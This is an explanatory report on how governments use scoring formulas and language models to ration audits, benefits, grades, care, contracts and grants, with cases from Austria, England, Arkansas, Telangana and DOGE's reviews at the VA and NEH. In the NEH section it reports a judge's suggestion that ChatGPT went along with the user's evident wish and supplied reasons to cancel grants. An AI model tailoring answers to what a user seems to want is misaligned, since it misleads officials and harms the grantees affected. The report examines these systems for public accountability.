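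Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Among them, the IRS audited Black claimants much more often than others. The researchers used random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns. When returns were chosen to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax, Black claimants were not audited at a higher rate. Their audit rate tended to rise when returns were chosen to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

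The taxpayers an agency audits depend on what its score is designed to predict. For example, one hypothetical return has an 80% chance of a $500 error in a tax credit, and another has a 30% chance of $20,000 in undeclared business income. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible will choose the first. An agency that wants to recover the most money will choose the second, because the expected amount is $6,000 instead of $400. The two methods select different kinds of taxpayer even if neither uses race.

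The IRS has a practical reason to audit returns that claim credits but report no business income: it can check many credits by post, while business income takes an experienced auditor more time. Researchers found that limiting audits of complicated returns tended to raise the audit rate for Black claimants. A fairer method may therefore need more skilled staff, although it could bring in more tax per audit.

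In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on certain credits, including the Earned Income Tax Credit, and change how it selected returns.

### French swimming pools

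France's tax authority has used software to look for property instead of ranking people. A private pool raises a home's taxable value, so owners must declare it. A trial that began in 2021 in nine departments used software developed with Google and the consulting firm Capgemini to search aerial photographs for pools and compare them with property records. By August 2022 it had helped find more than 20,000 undeclared pools and bring in about €10 million, or roughly €500 per pool. The authority then extended the project to the rest of the country.

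French newspapers put the software's error rate at about 30% in 2022, and its mistakes included confusing solar panels with pools. But an official could compare the photograph with the property record before writing to the owner, and an owner without a pool could easily prove it. The evidence also directly concerned the thing being taxed. A welfare recipient with a high risk score has a harder time clearing herself, because the score contains no specific claim that she could disprove.

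## Formulas that ration care, job support and grades

A formula that divides up something scarce is harder to judge than a fraud score that wrongly flags an honest person, because somebody has to get less even when the formula works as intended. Austria has used such a formula for job support, England for exam grades, Arkansas for home care and the Indian state of Telangana for subsidised food. People disputed the accuracy of all four and also disagreed about who deserved what.

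### Austria's jobseeker model

In 2016 Austria's public employment service, AMS, began work on a model to predict whether an unemployed person would find a job. It piloted the model from late 2018 and planned to make its use compulsory in January 2021. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published an example of its equation. Like Allegheny County's model, it uses logistic regression. This formula turns a person's total score into a probability:

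chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The starting point is an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, has worked steadily in services, has no earlier unemployment and lives in a district with plenty of jobs. His score of 0.10 gives him a 52% chance. These are some of the weights for people who differ from him.

| Fact about the jobseeker | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Woman with care responsibilities (additional) | −0.15 |
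| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Completed apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Unemployed at some point in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| Unemployed at some point in three or four of them | +1.98 |

The last two weights look odd because earlier unemployment raises the score. They probably reflect seasonal workers, whose employers lay them off and rehire them every year.

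AMS used the probabilities to sort people into three groups. Only work without a subsidy counted.

| Group | Test | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months | Quick job placement, with savings on courses |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the money |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within two years | Counselling and case management, but no expensive specialist training |

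Take a 35-year-old mother who finished an apprenticeship and lives in a district with plenty of jobs. She has worked steadily in services for four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment:

score = 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 − 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.61

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.61)) ≈ 65%

A father with the same record would have a score of 0.90 and a 71% chance, because the model counted care responsibilities only for women. He would be in the high group, while she would almost certainly be in the middle one. Without a child, she would have a 68% chance and also be in the high group.

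The working system was more complicated, with 96 models for people with different records and lengths of unemployment. *Anhang 1 Interaktionsmodell* sets out a fuller version of the example equation, with 371 terms, including combinations such as being a woman over 50. This version gives the mother 63% and the father 68%, so they would still be in different groups.

In this example the lower score helps the mother, because AMS planned to spend most on the middle group. AMS used this point to defend the system. In *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, training slides for AMS advisers, Marte-Huainigg (2020) argued that the system exposed disadvantages in the labour market without causing them, and that most women were in the middle group. The published figures support the second claim for newly unemployed people with complete records, of whom 74% of the women and 58% of the men were in the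 middle group.

Women in the low group had more to lose. At the start of unemployment, 5% of women and 3% of men were in this group, but it made up 45% of cases among people still unemployed after a year and 65% after two years. Holl and colleagues did not print the long-term equation used to assign people to it. If that equation also gave negative weights to women and carers, some women would have lost access to the most expensive courses as a result. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the low group could still get 90–95% of support measures. AMS also promised help to people over 50 and people with registered disabilities, whatever their score.

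Holl and colleagues put the accuracy of predictions for the low group at 85% for new cases. That group had about 17,600 cases in their data, so roughly 2,600 people found enough work after the model had predicted they would not.

The model estimated how likely people were to find work, not how much a course would help them, so even perfect predictions would not have been enough for AMS to decide where to spend its money. A course that raises one person's chance of finding work from 20% to 40% does more good than one that raises another's from 60% to 65%. AMS also left the low group out of its 2020 targets for the success of its programmes, which gave local offices less reason to find out how much courses helped people in that group.

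### The ban and the five-year lawsuit

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless AMS could show a proper legal basis. It objected that no statute specifically allowed this kind of profiling. It also feared that advisers would adopt the computer's result without question, which would make the classification the kind of automated decision that EU data protection law generally prohibits.

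A federal court lifted the ban that December because advisers had the final say. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023). Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The Austrian judges applied the same reasoning to the jobseeker score. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established how much the score influenced advisers.

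On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS. It found that advisers had to interview each person first and could correct the calculated value, and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. AMS also monitored how often advisers made corrections. These safeguards are reasonable in principle, but officials in Poland who could change the results of a similar system rarely did so.

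The court victory was of little use to AMS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete its work in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive the project and that such a system would probably use AI instead of regression today.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus. Pupils in England were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards a grade for every pupil and a ranking of the pupils from best to worst. For larger classes, the boards used the ranking but not the teachers' grades.

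The exam regulator, Ofqual, explained the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, the model started from the school's results in the same subject over the previous three years. It then corrected them for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones, as measured by exams they had taken at a younger age:

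share at a grade = past share + (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

The correction was smaller if the boards could not trace every pupil's earlier results.

Suppose that 10% of a school's history pupils used to get an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. This year 20 pupils take history, and they did as well in their earlier exams as their predecessors. The top two get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. The pupil ranked third gets a B, even if her teacher gave her an A. If the pupils' earlier exam results had predicted five percentage points more As, the top three would have got an A, including her.

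The model based each pupil's grade largely on the results of other pupils. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record had little chance of a top grade, and the lowest-ranked pupil could fail because earlier pupils ranked last had usually failed.

The method does not work for very small classes, since one pupil in a class of four is a quarter of the distribution. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five pupils or fewer, and combined them with the statistical result for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sound but unfair in effect, because teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's and private schools have more small classes. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2.0 points in comprehensives, the main type of state school.

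When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's grade. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people dress, bathe and eat. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care to award. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours instead.

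A nurse still visited each person and filled in a long questionnaire. The software used about 60 of the answers, such as whether the person had lost weight or needed a ventilator, to assign them to one of a fixed set of groups. Each group had a set number of hours of care a week, which the nurse could not increase. A single answer could therefore move someone into another group and change their hours considerably. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

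Bradley Ledgerwood and six others sued in 2017. They told the court that the algorithm had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, to a level that did not meet their needs. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their care while the case continued.

The litigation also exposed coding errors. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. A separate error in how the program handled cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. The people affected could hardly have found either error themselves, because they saw only the number of hours.

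In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen banned the algorithm, which by then set the hours of about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). He found that the department had not given the public adequate notice; his ruling did not rest on the errors or the cuts. The department's own summary, *Court Ordered Information*, records that the notice had not explained the nature and significance of the new method. The department quickly adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Davis, in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, reports that Griffen held the department in contempt of court. The state's Supreme Court reversed that finding by five votes to two in April 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*.

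A ruling about notice can force an agency to explain its formula, but it does not decide how much help a person who cannot dress herself should get. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023), the department later settled another lawsuit over care that had been wrongly reduced or ended, and promised changes to prevent further wrongful cuts.

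### Food support in Telangana

Telangana, in southern India, gives poor households ration cards for subsidised food. Since 2016 it has used a system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who qualifies. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains that the system uses entity resolution, a technique for working out which records in different databases belong to the same person.

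Such software compares the names, addresses and other details in two records and estimates how similar they are. If the similarity passes a threshold, it treats the records as belonging to one person. The state then applies its eligibility rules to the combined record, under which a car, for example, can count against a household. With a low threshold, the software merges strangers who have similar names, while a high one makes it miss real matches because the same name may have several spellings.

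Bee, a poor widow, lost her food support because the system matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, uncovered the case in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center also published. Officials could reject a match, but they had to give reasons and evidence to do so. They needed neither to accept one, which made accepting easier.

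The state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Some of the cancellations predate the Samagra Vedika algorithm, although critics often attribute all of them to it. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* also describes a separate exercise that used national identity numbers to remove duplicate cards. Many of the cancellations may have been correct.

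S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, took the state to court. The High Court dismissed his case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) called that order "cryptic" and told the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field, which would give most cardholders their first chance to be heard.

By July 2022, officials had reviewed 205,734 cases and found that 15,471 households (7.5%) were eligible after all, according to figures The Reporters' Collective obtained. If the same share applied to every cancelled card, the state would have wrongly removed about 140,000 households. But the reviewed cases may not be typical, and households that had moved away or given up could not easily prove they were eligible.

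The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards before they could get rations. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards that deleted 20 lakh names* (2024) found that the state was using the same system to process new applications in January 2024.

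### Policy choices hidden in numbers

Each of these systems contains numbers that look technical but determine who gets what. In Austria, raising the 25% cut-off would have barred more people from expensive training. Ofqual's limit of about five pupils determined which pupils' teacher-assessed grades it would accept. In Arkansas the department set the hours of care for each group, and in Telangana a matching threshold determined how likely the state was to mistake one person for another. A legislature is much less likely to debate a weight of −0.15 than a rule that mothers who have been out of work for a year should get less training.

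The most important choice may be what to do with the score. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) found that countries differ considerably in which risk groups their employment services target. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, uses a similar prediction to contact the people at highest risk first, while Austria planned to concentrate on the middle group. A mother rated high-risk could therefore move up the queue in Flanders but lose access to a course in Austria, even if both models were equally accurate.

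*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) compares the two policies in a simplified model of an employment service, where 60% of women and 20% of everyone else have care responsibilities. People with those responsibilities or less education are less likely to find work. The Flemish-style policy gives a training place to everyone with care responsibilities. The Austrian-style policy gives women with one of the two disadvantages a 66% chance of a place and women with both no chance. The gap between women and others in finding work then widens to 17 percentage points.

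The researchers chose these figures, so the result shows what such a policy can do, not what happened in Austria. But *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024), a larger simulation study, also found no support for the claim that the Austrian approach is more efficient. Efficiency was the main reason for giving the weakest group less. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Allhutter, Cech and colleagues treat the system as a way of putting austerity into practice.

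Ofqual consulted on its plans and received 12,623 responses (Ofqual, 2020). But respondents were commenting before the model was finished, on principles such as keeping grades in line with earlier years. Few people object to consistent standards, and hardly anyone could have foreseen that a pupil's grade would depend on whether her class had four pupils or 20. Ofqual published the full method only on results day.

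### People also ration unevenly

Defenders of formulas reply that officials are not always careful and impartial. England's A-level grades are good evidence for this. In 2019 about 25% were A or above. In 2020, once teachers' grades replaced the model's, the figure was about 38%, and pupils had not improved that much in a year. Teachers may have given borderline pupils the benefit of the doubt, but this put pupils with stricter teachers at a disadvantage. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) gave the need for consistent judgements between schools as the reason for using a statistical model.

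Marte-Huainigg's slides mention similar earlier complaints about AMS, that its advisers made arbitrary decisions and sent people on pointless courses. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers before trying its fraud model, it found that they were biased too.

The federal agency that oversees Medicaid would not let Arkansas return to the old method. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the agency told the state after Griffen's ruling that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Two nurses may well have given the same person different hours. The state could have measured how much nurses differed by having several assess the same people independently, and then compared their answers with the algorithm's. Consistency alone is a poor reason to prefer the algorithm, because it was consistently wrong about cerebral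 palsy for everyone who had the condition.

The better argument for a formula is that people can inspect it. If an adviser privately thinks mothers are hard to place, there is no number for anyone to challenge. AMS published its weight for women with care responsibilities, so critics could object to it before the system became compulsory. Pupils in England and disabled people in Arkansas learned how the formulas worked only after the formulas had produced their grades or cut their care.

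## Language models in ministries and agencies

Austria could publish the weight its formula gave to mothers, but an official using a language model cannot do the same, because none of the model's billions of numbers stands for a single fact about a case. Agencies steer these models with written instructions called prompts, which are the closest thing to a rule that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders have been able to read the prompts behind two American spending reviews from 2025.

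Amsterdam spent about four years on a fraud model for a single type of application. A language model, by contrast, needs no past cases from the agency, and the same model can switch from sorting contracts to summarising interviews with a change of prompt. One person can therefore arrange to delegate work to it in a day, before anyone has tested the result.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the prompt, the document and the text so far. If a requested fact is missing from the document, the model may supply a plausible one. It produces explanations in the same way, so if the prompt is written so that the verdict comes first, the explanation will tend to fit it. Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them more accurate, but what they write can still omit something that influenced the result.

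### The veterans' contracts script

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran, helped the VA with its review. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote a script the next day, using AI to write some of the code, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

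The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to an OpenAI model. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. Then, in a second pass, it assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. The prompt also listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly do themselves. It included an instruction to flag work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but did not define the term.

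Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces an opening instruction for DOGE's model to spare medical record systems and computer infrastructure that directly supported care. The model still flagged several internet service contracts, one of them because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". A hospital can't open its electronic records without a connection, but the prompt included no explanation of how VA hospitals work.

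The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Some wrong values came from outdated versions of a contract, and others from an unrelated number on the page. Lavingia could have avoided the problem by looking up the values in a public spending database instead of using AI. He told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected these errors.

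In one case, the model found no information about a contract and marked every field "not found". It then treated the contract as one for administrative support and labelled it "munchable". The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. A better-designed program would have referred the file to a person.

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after looking at early results. But ProPublica found that the only clarifications they added about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only missed contracts will increase the number of wrong flags with any model.

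The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica had found at least two dozen of them on the script's list. These included contracts for maintenance of a gene sequencer used in cancer research and for analysis of blood samples for a research project. The overlap may be much larger, because the VA had not published a full list of its cancellations. Officials might also have cancelled some of the listed contracts without the script.

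Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and that he would never recommend following his code's output blindly. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff made the decisions after several reviews. Employees told ProPublica that in the weeks before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. Many employees could not find out who made the final decision. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

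Some of these faults came from the model. Lavingia used an older one because the VA already had a contract for it, although OpenAI then sold models that could take in more than 50 times as much text. A current model could read a whole contract and would be much less likely to misread its value. Someone would still have to specify which services a hospital depends on and whether the VA had staff to take over the work during a hiring freeze.

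### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The same order led DOGE to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The grantees sued, and the documents and testimony they obtained make this one of the best-documented uses of a language model in government. The judge's 143-page decision, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), sets out the evidence.

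NEH staff had rated the agency's grants for any connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee in his twenties, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No", include a brief explanation, and keep the whole reply under 120 characters.

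Almost every part of that request favoured a "yes". The words "at all" meant that even the slightest connection to DEI counted. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its explanation, in a reply of about 20 words.

ChatGPT returned "yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, with the explanation that this would celebrate the area's historic architecture and culture. It also returned "yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws, with the explanation that it would help people understand Roman history. For a study of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes, it returned "yes", the tag "#DEI" and an explanation that had no apparent connection to the subject.

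McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible because language models tend to go along with their users, but nobody tested it. Someone could have asked the same model whether each grant had nothing to do with DEI, or mixed in descriptions that humanities experts had already classified, and compared the answers.

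Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet, under the heading "DEI Rationale". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without being told where the explanations came from. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. DOGE sent the notices from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

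The notice that the judge quotes did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. It told grantees that their project no longer met the agency's needs and priorities and that the money would go towards the president's agenda. The 27 documents that the government first gave the court as its complete record did not mention ChatGPT either. Its use came to light only after the judge ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. A grantee who accepted the notice without challenging it would not have learned that a chatbot had helped select her project for termination.

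On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. She found that the government had violated freedom of speech by ending 1,057 grants solely because it associated them with DEI, and that it had also violated the right to equal protection. DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and that the government could not name one case in which Fox had rejected ChatGPT's answer and kept a grant.

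The ruling did not depend on the absurd classifications, although they attracted attention. McMahon was just as critical of the cancellation of a film about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust, which Fox still considered to be about DEI when lawyers questioned him. Cancelling grants for DEI projects would have been equally unlawful if a newer model had identified those projects perfectly.

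The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that NEH has begun to restore the grants. The money comes late for some grantees, who had taken a year's unpaid leave to do the work.

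### Repealing and writing rules

DOGE also wanted to use language models to identify federal regulations to cut. A July 2025 presentation estimated that about 100,000 of some 200,000 regulations could be eliminated, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes the presentation's claim that DOGE's AI tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks.

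*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the housing department's instructions for the tool, became public through a freedom of information request. The model compares each section of a regulation with the statute behind it and classifies the section as required by the statute or not. Staff review its recommendations in a spreadsheet and agree or disagree. The software then drafts the legal documents for the repeal and groups public comments by argument. Once officials have picked the arguments they accept, it drafts the final rule.

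Staff make the final decision, but the process favours deletion, which is "the default case". An official should write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, while one sentence is enough to justify deleting a section that the tool would keep. Officials in Telangana similarly had to justify rejecting a computer match but not accepting one.

Asking the model whether a statute requires a rule is also a narrow test, because a rule can be lawful and useful without being required. Congress often allows an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one, and leaves the details to people who know the subject. The tool's nine criteria include some legal questions, such as whether a rule exceeds the agency's powers. They also include whether the rule's costs appear to outweigh its benefits and whether it holds back innovation, which are political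 judgements that a model can't settle by reading the statute.

DOGE claimed in its slides that AI would cut the work by 93%, but this was a sales estimate rather than a measurement. It estimated that lawyers without AI would need ten hours to analyse and respond to more than 100,000 comments. If that means the whole set, they would have about a third of a second for each comment. The estimate may instead spread the work over many sections of a rule, but a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks.

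It is unclear whether the housing department has repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that the documents don't show any such repeal and that the department does not list the tool in its inventory of AI uses. The 1,083 "decisions" show how quickly the spreadsheet was filled in, but repealing a rule requires considerably more than a spreadsheet entry.

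The Department of Transportation plans to use a language model to write new rules. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft one, and the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gemini used a topic from the audience to produce something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee said it lacked the text of the rule itself.

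Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and he expected a first draft to take no more than 20 minutes. ProPublica, citing notes of a January 2026 meeting, quotes him as saying, "We want good enough." According to an employee, the department had already used AI on an aviation rule that was still unpublished. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes in rules on aircraft and gas pipelines.

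Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought that agencies should try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism. A model can save time by finding related rules or checking that a draft uses its terms consistently. But a federal rule must rest on reasons the agency actually had. An agency sets out its evidence and answers objections in a rule's explanatory text, though the presenter dismissed much of this text in the department's documents as "word salad". If Gemini writes it after officials have already decided, a court may well question whether anyone at the agency actually held the reasons given.

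*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (April 2026) notes that agencies are developing tools to sort public comments and that the Treasury has a tool that identifies rules to rescind and drafts the documents. The United Arab Emirates has similar plans for its laws. None of these announcements includes a measured error rate.

### Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatment

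In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a six-year trial called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Under WISeR, doctors can request advance approval for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. If they don't, a reviewer examines the claim before Medicare pays.

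Private technology companies run the reviews. Their software reads the request and the medical records and compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, and the patient keeps the usual right to appeal.

Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of its work. With a 15% share, for example, a company would earn $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure, if the refusal stands, and nothing for approving it. The clinician who signs the refusal works for that company. Medicare argues that the quality adjustment and its own audits will discourage wrongful refusals. A company that ignored the coverage rules could also lose its place in the trial.

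A fair test of the trial would have independent clinicians review a random sample of both approvals and refusals without seeing the company's decisions. It would also follow patients who gave up after a refusal, because those who appeal are only some of the people affected. Lower spending would not prove that the trial had worked, since refusing necessary treatment also saves money. A high approval rate would not prove it either if approvals came weeks late.

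### Measured results from Britain

The British government has tested several of its language-model tools and published the results, including some unfavourable ones. Consult, one of the more successful tools, sorts responses to public consultations. A model proposes a list of themes, officials edit it, and the model then assigns each response to the themes that fit. Its first real use was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which had more than 2,000 responses.

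The developers compared Consult's assignments with those of officials and reported an average F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision with recall, the share of the right labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If both were 0.76, the tool would miss about a quarter of the labels officials had chosen, and about a quarter of its own labels would differ from theirs. People reading the same response also disagree about its themes, so these error rates are not as bad as they sound. If the ministry only wants to know which concerns came up most, the errors matter little as long as they don't all affect the same theme. They would matter much more if each label decided somebody's claim.

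In a later review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. The government estimates that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations, assuming that every department adopts it and that checking stays as quick.

In trials of office assistants, the reported time savings depend heavily on how they are measured. From September to December 2024, 20,000 officials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails and summarises documents and meetings. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and those who enjoy using it may overestimate the savings.

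The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial in the same months and evaluated it more closely. It found that Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails slightly faster and better than colleagues without it. They made presentations faster but worse, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. Most were satisfied with the tool, but the department found no robust evidence that it had made them more productive. Both trials are two years old, so the Excel result especially is weak evidence about current assistants. People using better assistants could easily still feel faster without getting more done.

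In 2024 the Home Office tested a higher-stakes tool that used GPT-4 to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, in which people explain why they would be in danger if they returned home. Caseworkers saved an average of 23 minutes per case. However, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the trial. The average saving therefore excludes these summaries, which an office using the tool in practice would first have to find.

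Fewer than half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information. An omission can be more dangerous than an obvious mistake, because a caseworker who reads only the summary won't notice that it left out an arrest the applicant mentioned. A current model would probably leave out less, but the Home Office would have to repeat the test to measure the difference. A second tool, which searched official information about applicants' home countries, saved 37 minutes per case. Its answers are easier to check because the caseworker can open the document it cites.

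Official trials also miss the staff who use chatbots without permission. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in English public services, with a focus on children with special educational needs. Some said council staff secretly put sensitive case notes into public tools such as ChatGPT. One said more than a thousand users a month were accessing ChatGPT from a council's network. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but language models may be shaping case files even in councils that have approved no AI tool, with no record of what the models contributed.

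### Agents that act in government systems

The tools described so far all produce text or labels for someone to use. An agent could also open a case file, request a missing document, update the record and start a payment. Governments have announced many such systems. The UAE wants agents in half of its federal work within two years. In January 2026 the British government announced an assistant for its website that would guide people through services, starting with job seekers. At a conference that month, Justin Ubert, a technology official at the US transport department, predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

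The evidence on results is much thinner. In a March 2025 email obtained by ProPublica, a VA official mentioned a small pilot of automation in disability claims. It had helped the department process 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, compared with an average of 130, and the official hoped to raise that share to 30%. That would greatly help waiting veterans if the decisions were right, but the email covers only speed.

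Speed is an especially incomplete measure for agents because their errors can build on each other. If an agent misreads a date at the second step of a ten-step case, it may carry out the remaining eight steps correctly but with the wrong date. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will get all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A better model makes fewer errors at each step, and checks between steps can catch a mistake before the agent acts on it.

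An agency can test an agent before giving it any power. It can run the agent on closed cases in a copy of its system, compare every change with what officials did, and have experts settle the differences. It can then let the agent prepare live cases without submitting them. The results worth publishing are the share of cases completed correctly, the harm done by errors, and how long the errors took to undo. An agent's error can be harder to undo than a bad summary because the agent may already have stopped someone's payment and sent the record to three other departments.

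## What human review catches

Agencies often defend a decision system by pointing to the official who can overrule it. Sweden's social insurance agency and the US Department of Veterans Affairs both did this when journalists reported faults in their systems. This defence holds only if officials notice the system's errors. Some do, but how many they catch depends heavily on how the agency organises their work.

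### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer can accept a wrong output, and she can also reverse a right one. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. An official corrects 40 of the wrong ones but also reverses 5% of the 900 right ones, which is 45. The final decisions contain 60 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than if nobody had reviewed them. Review reduces the number of errors only if

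share of wrong outputs reversed × number wrong > share of right outputs reversed × number right

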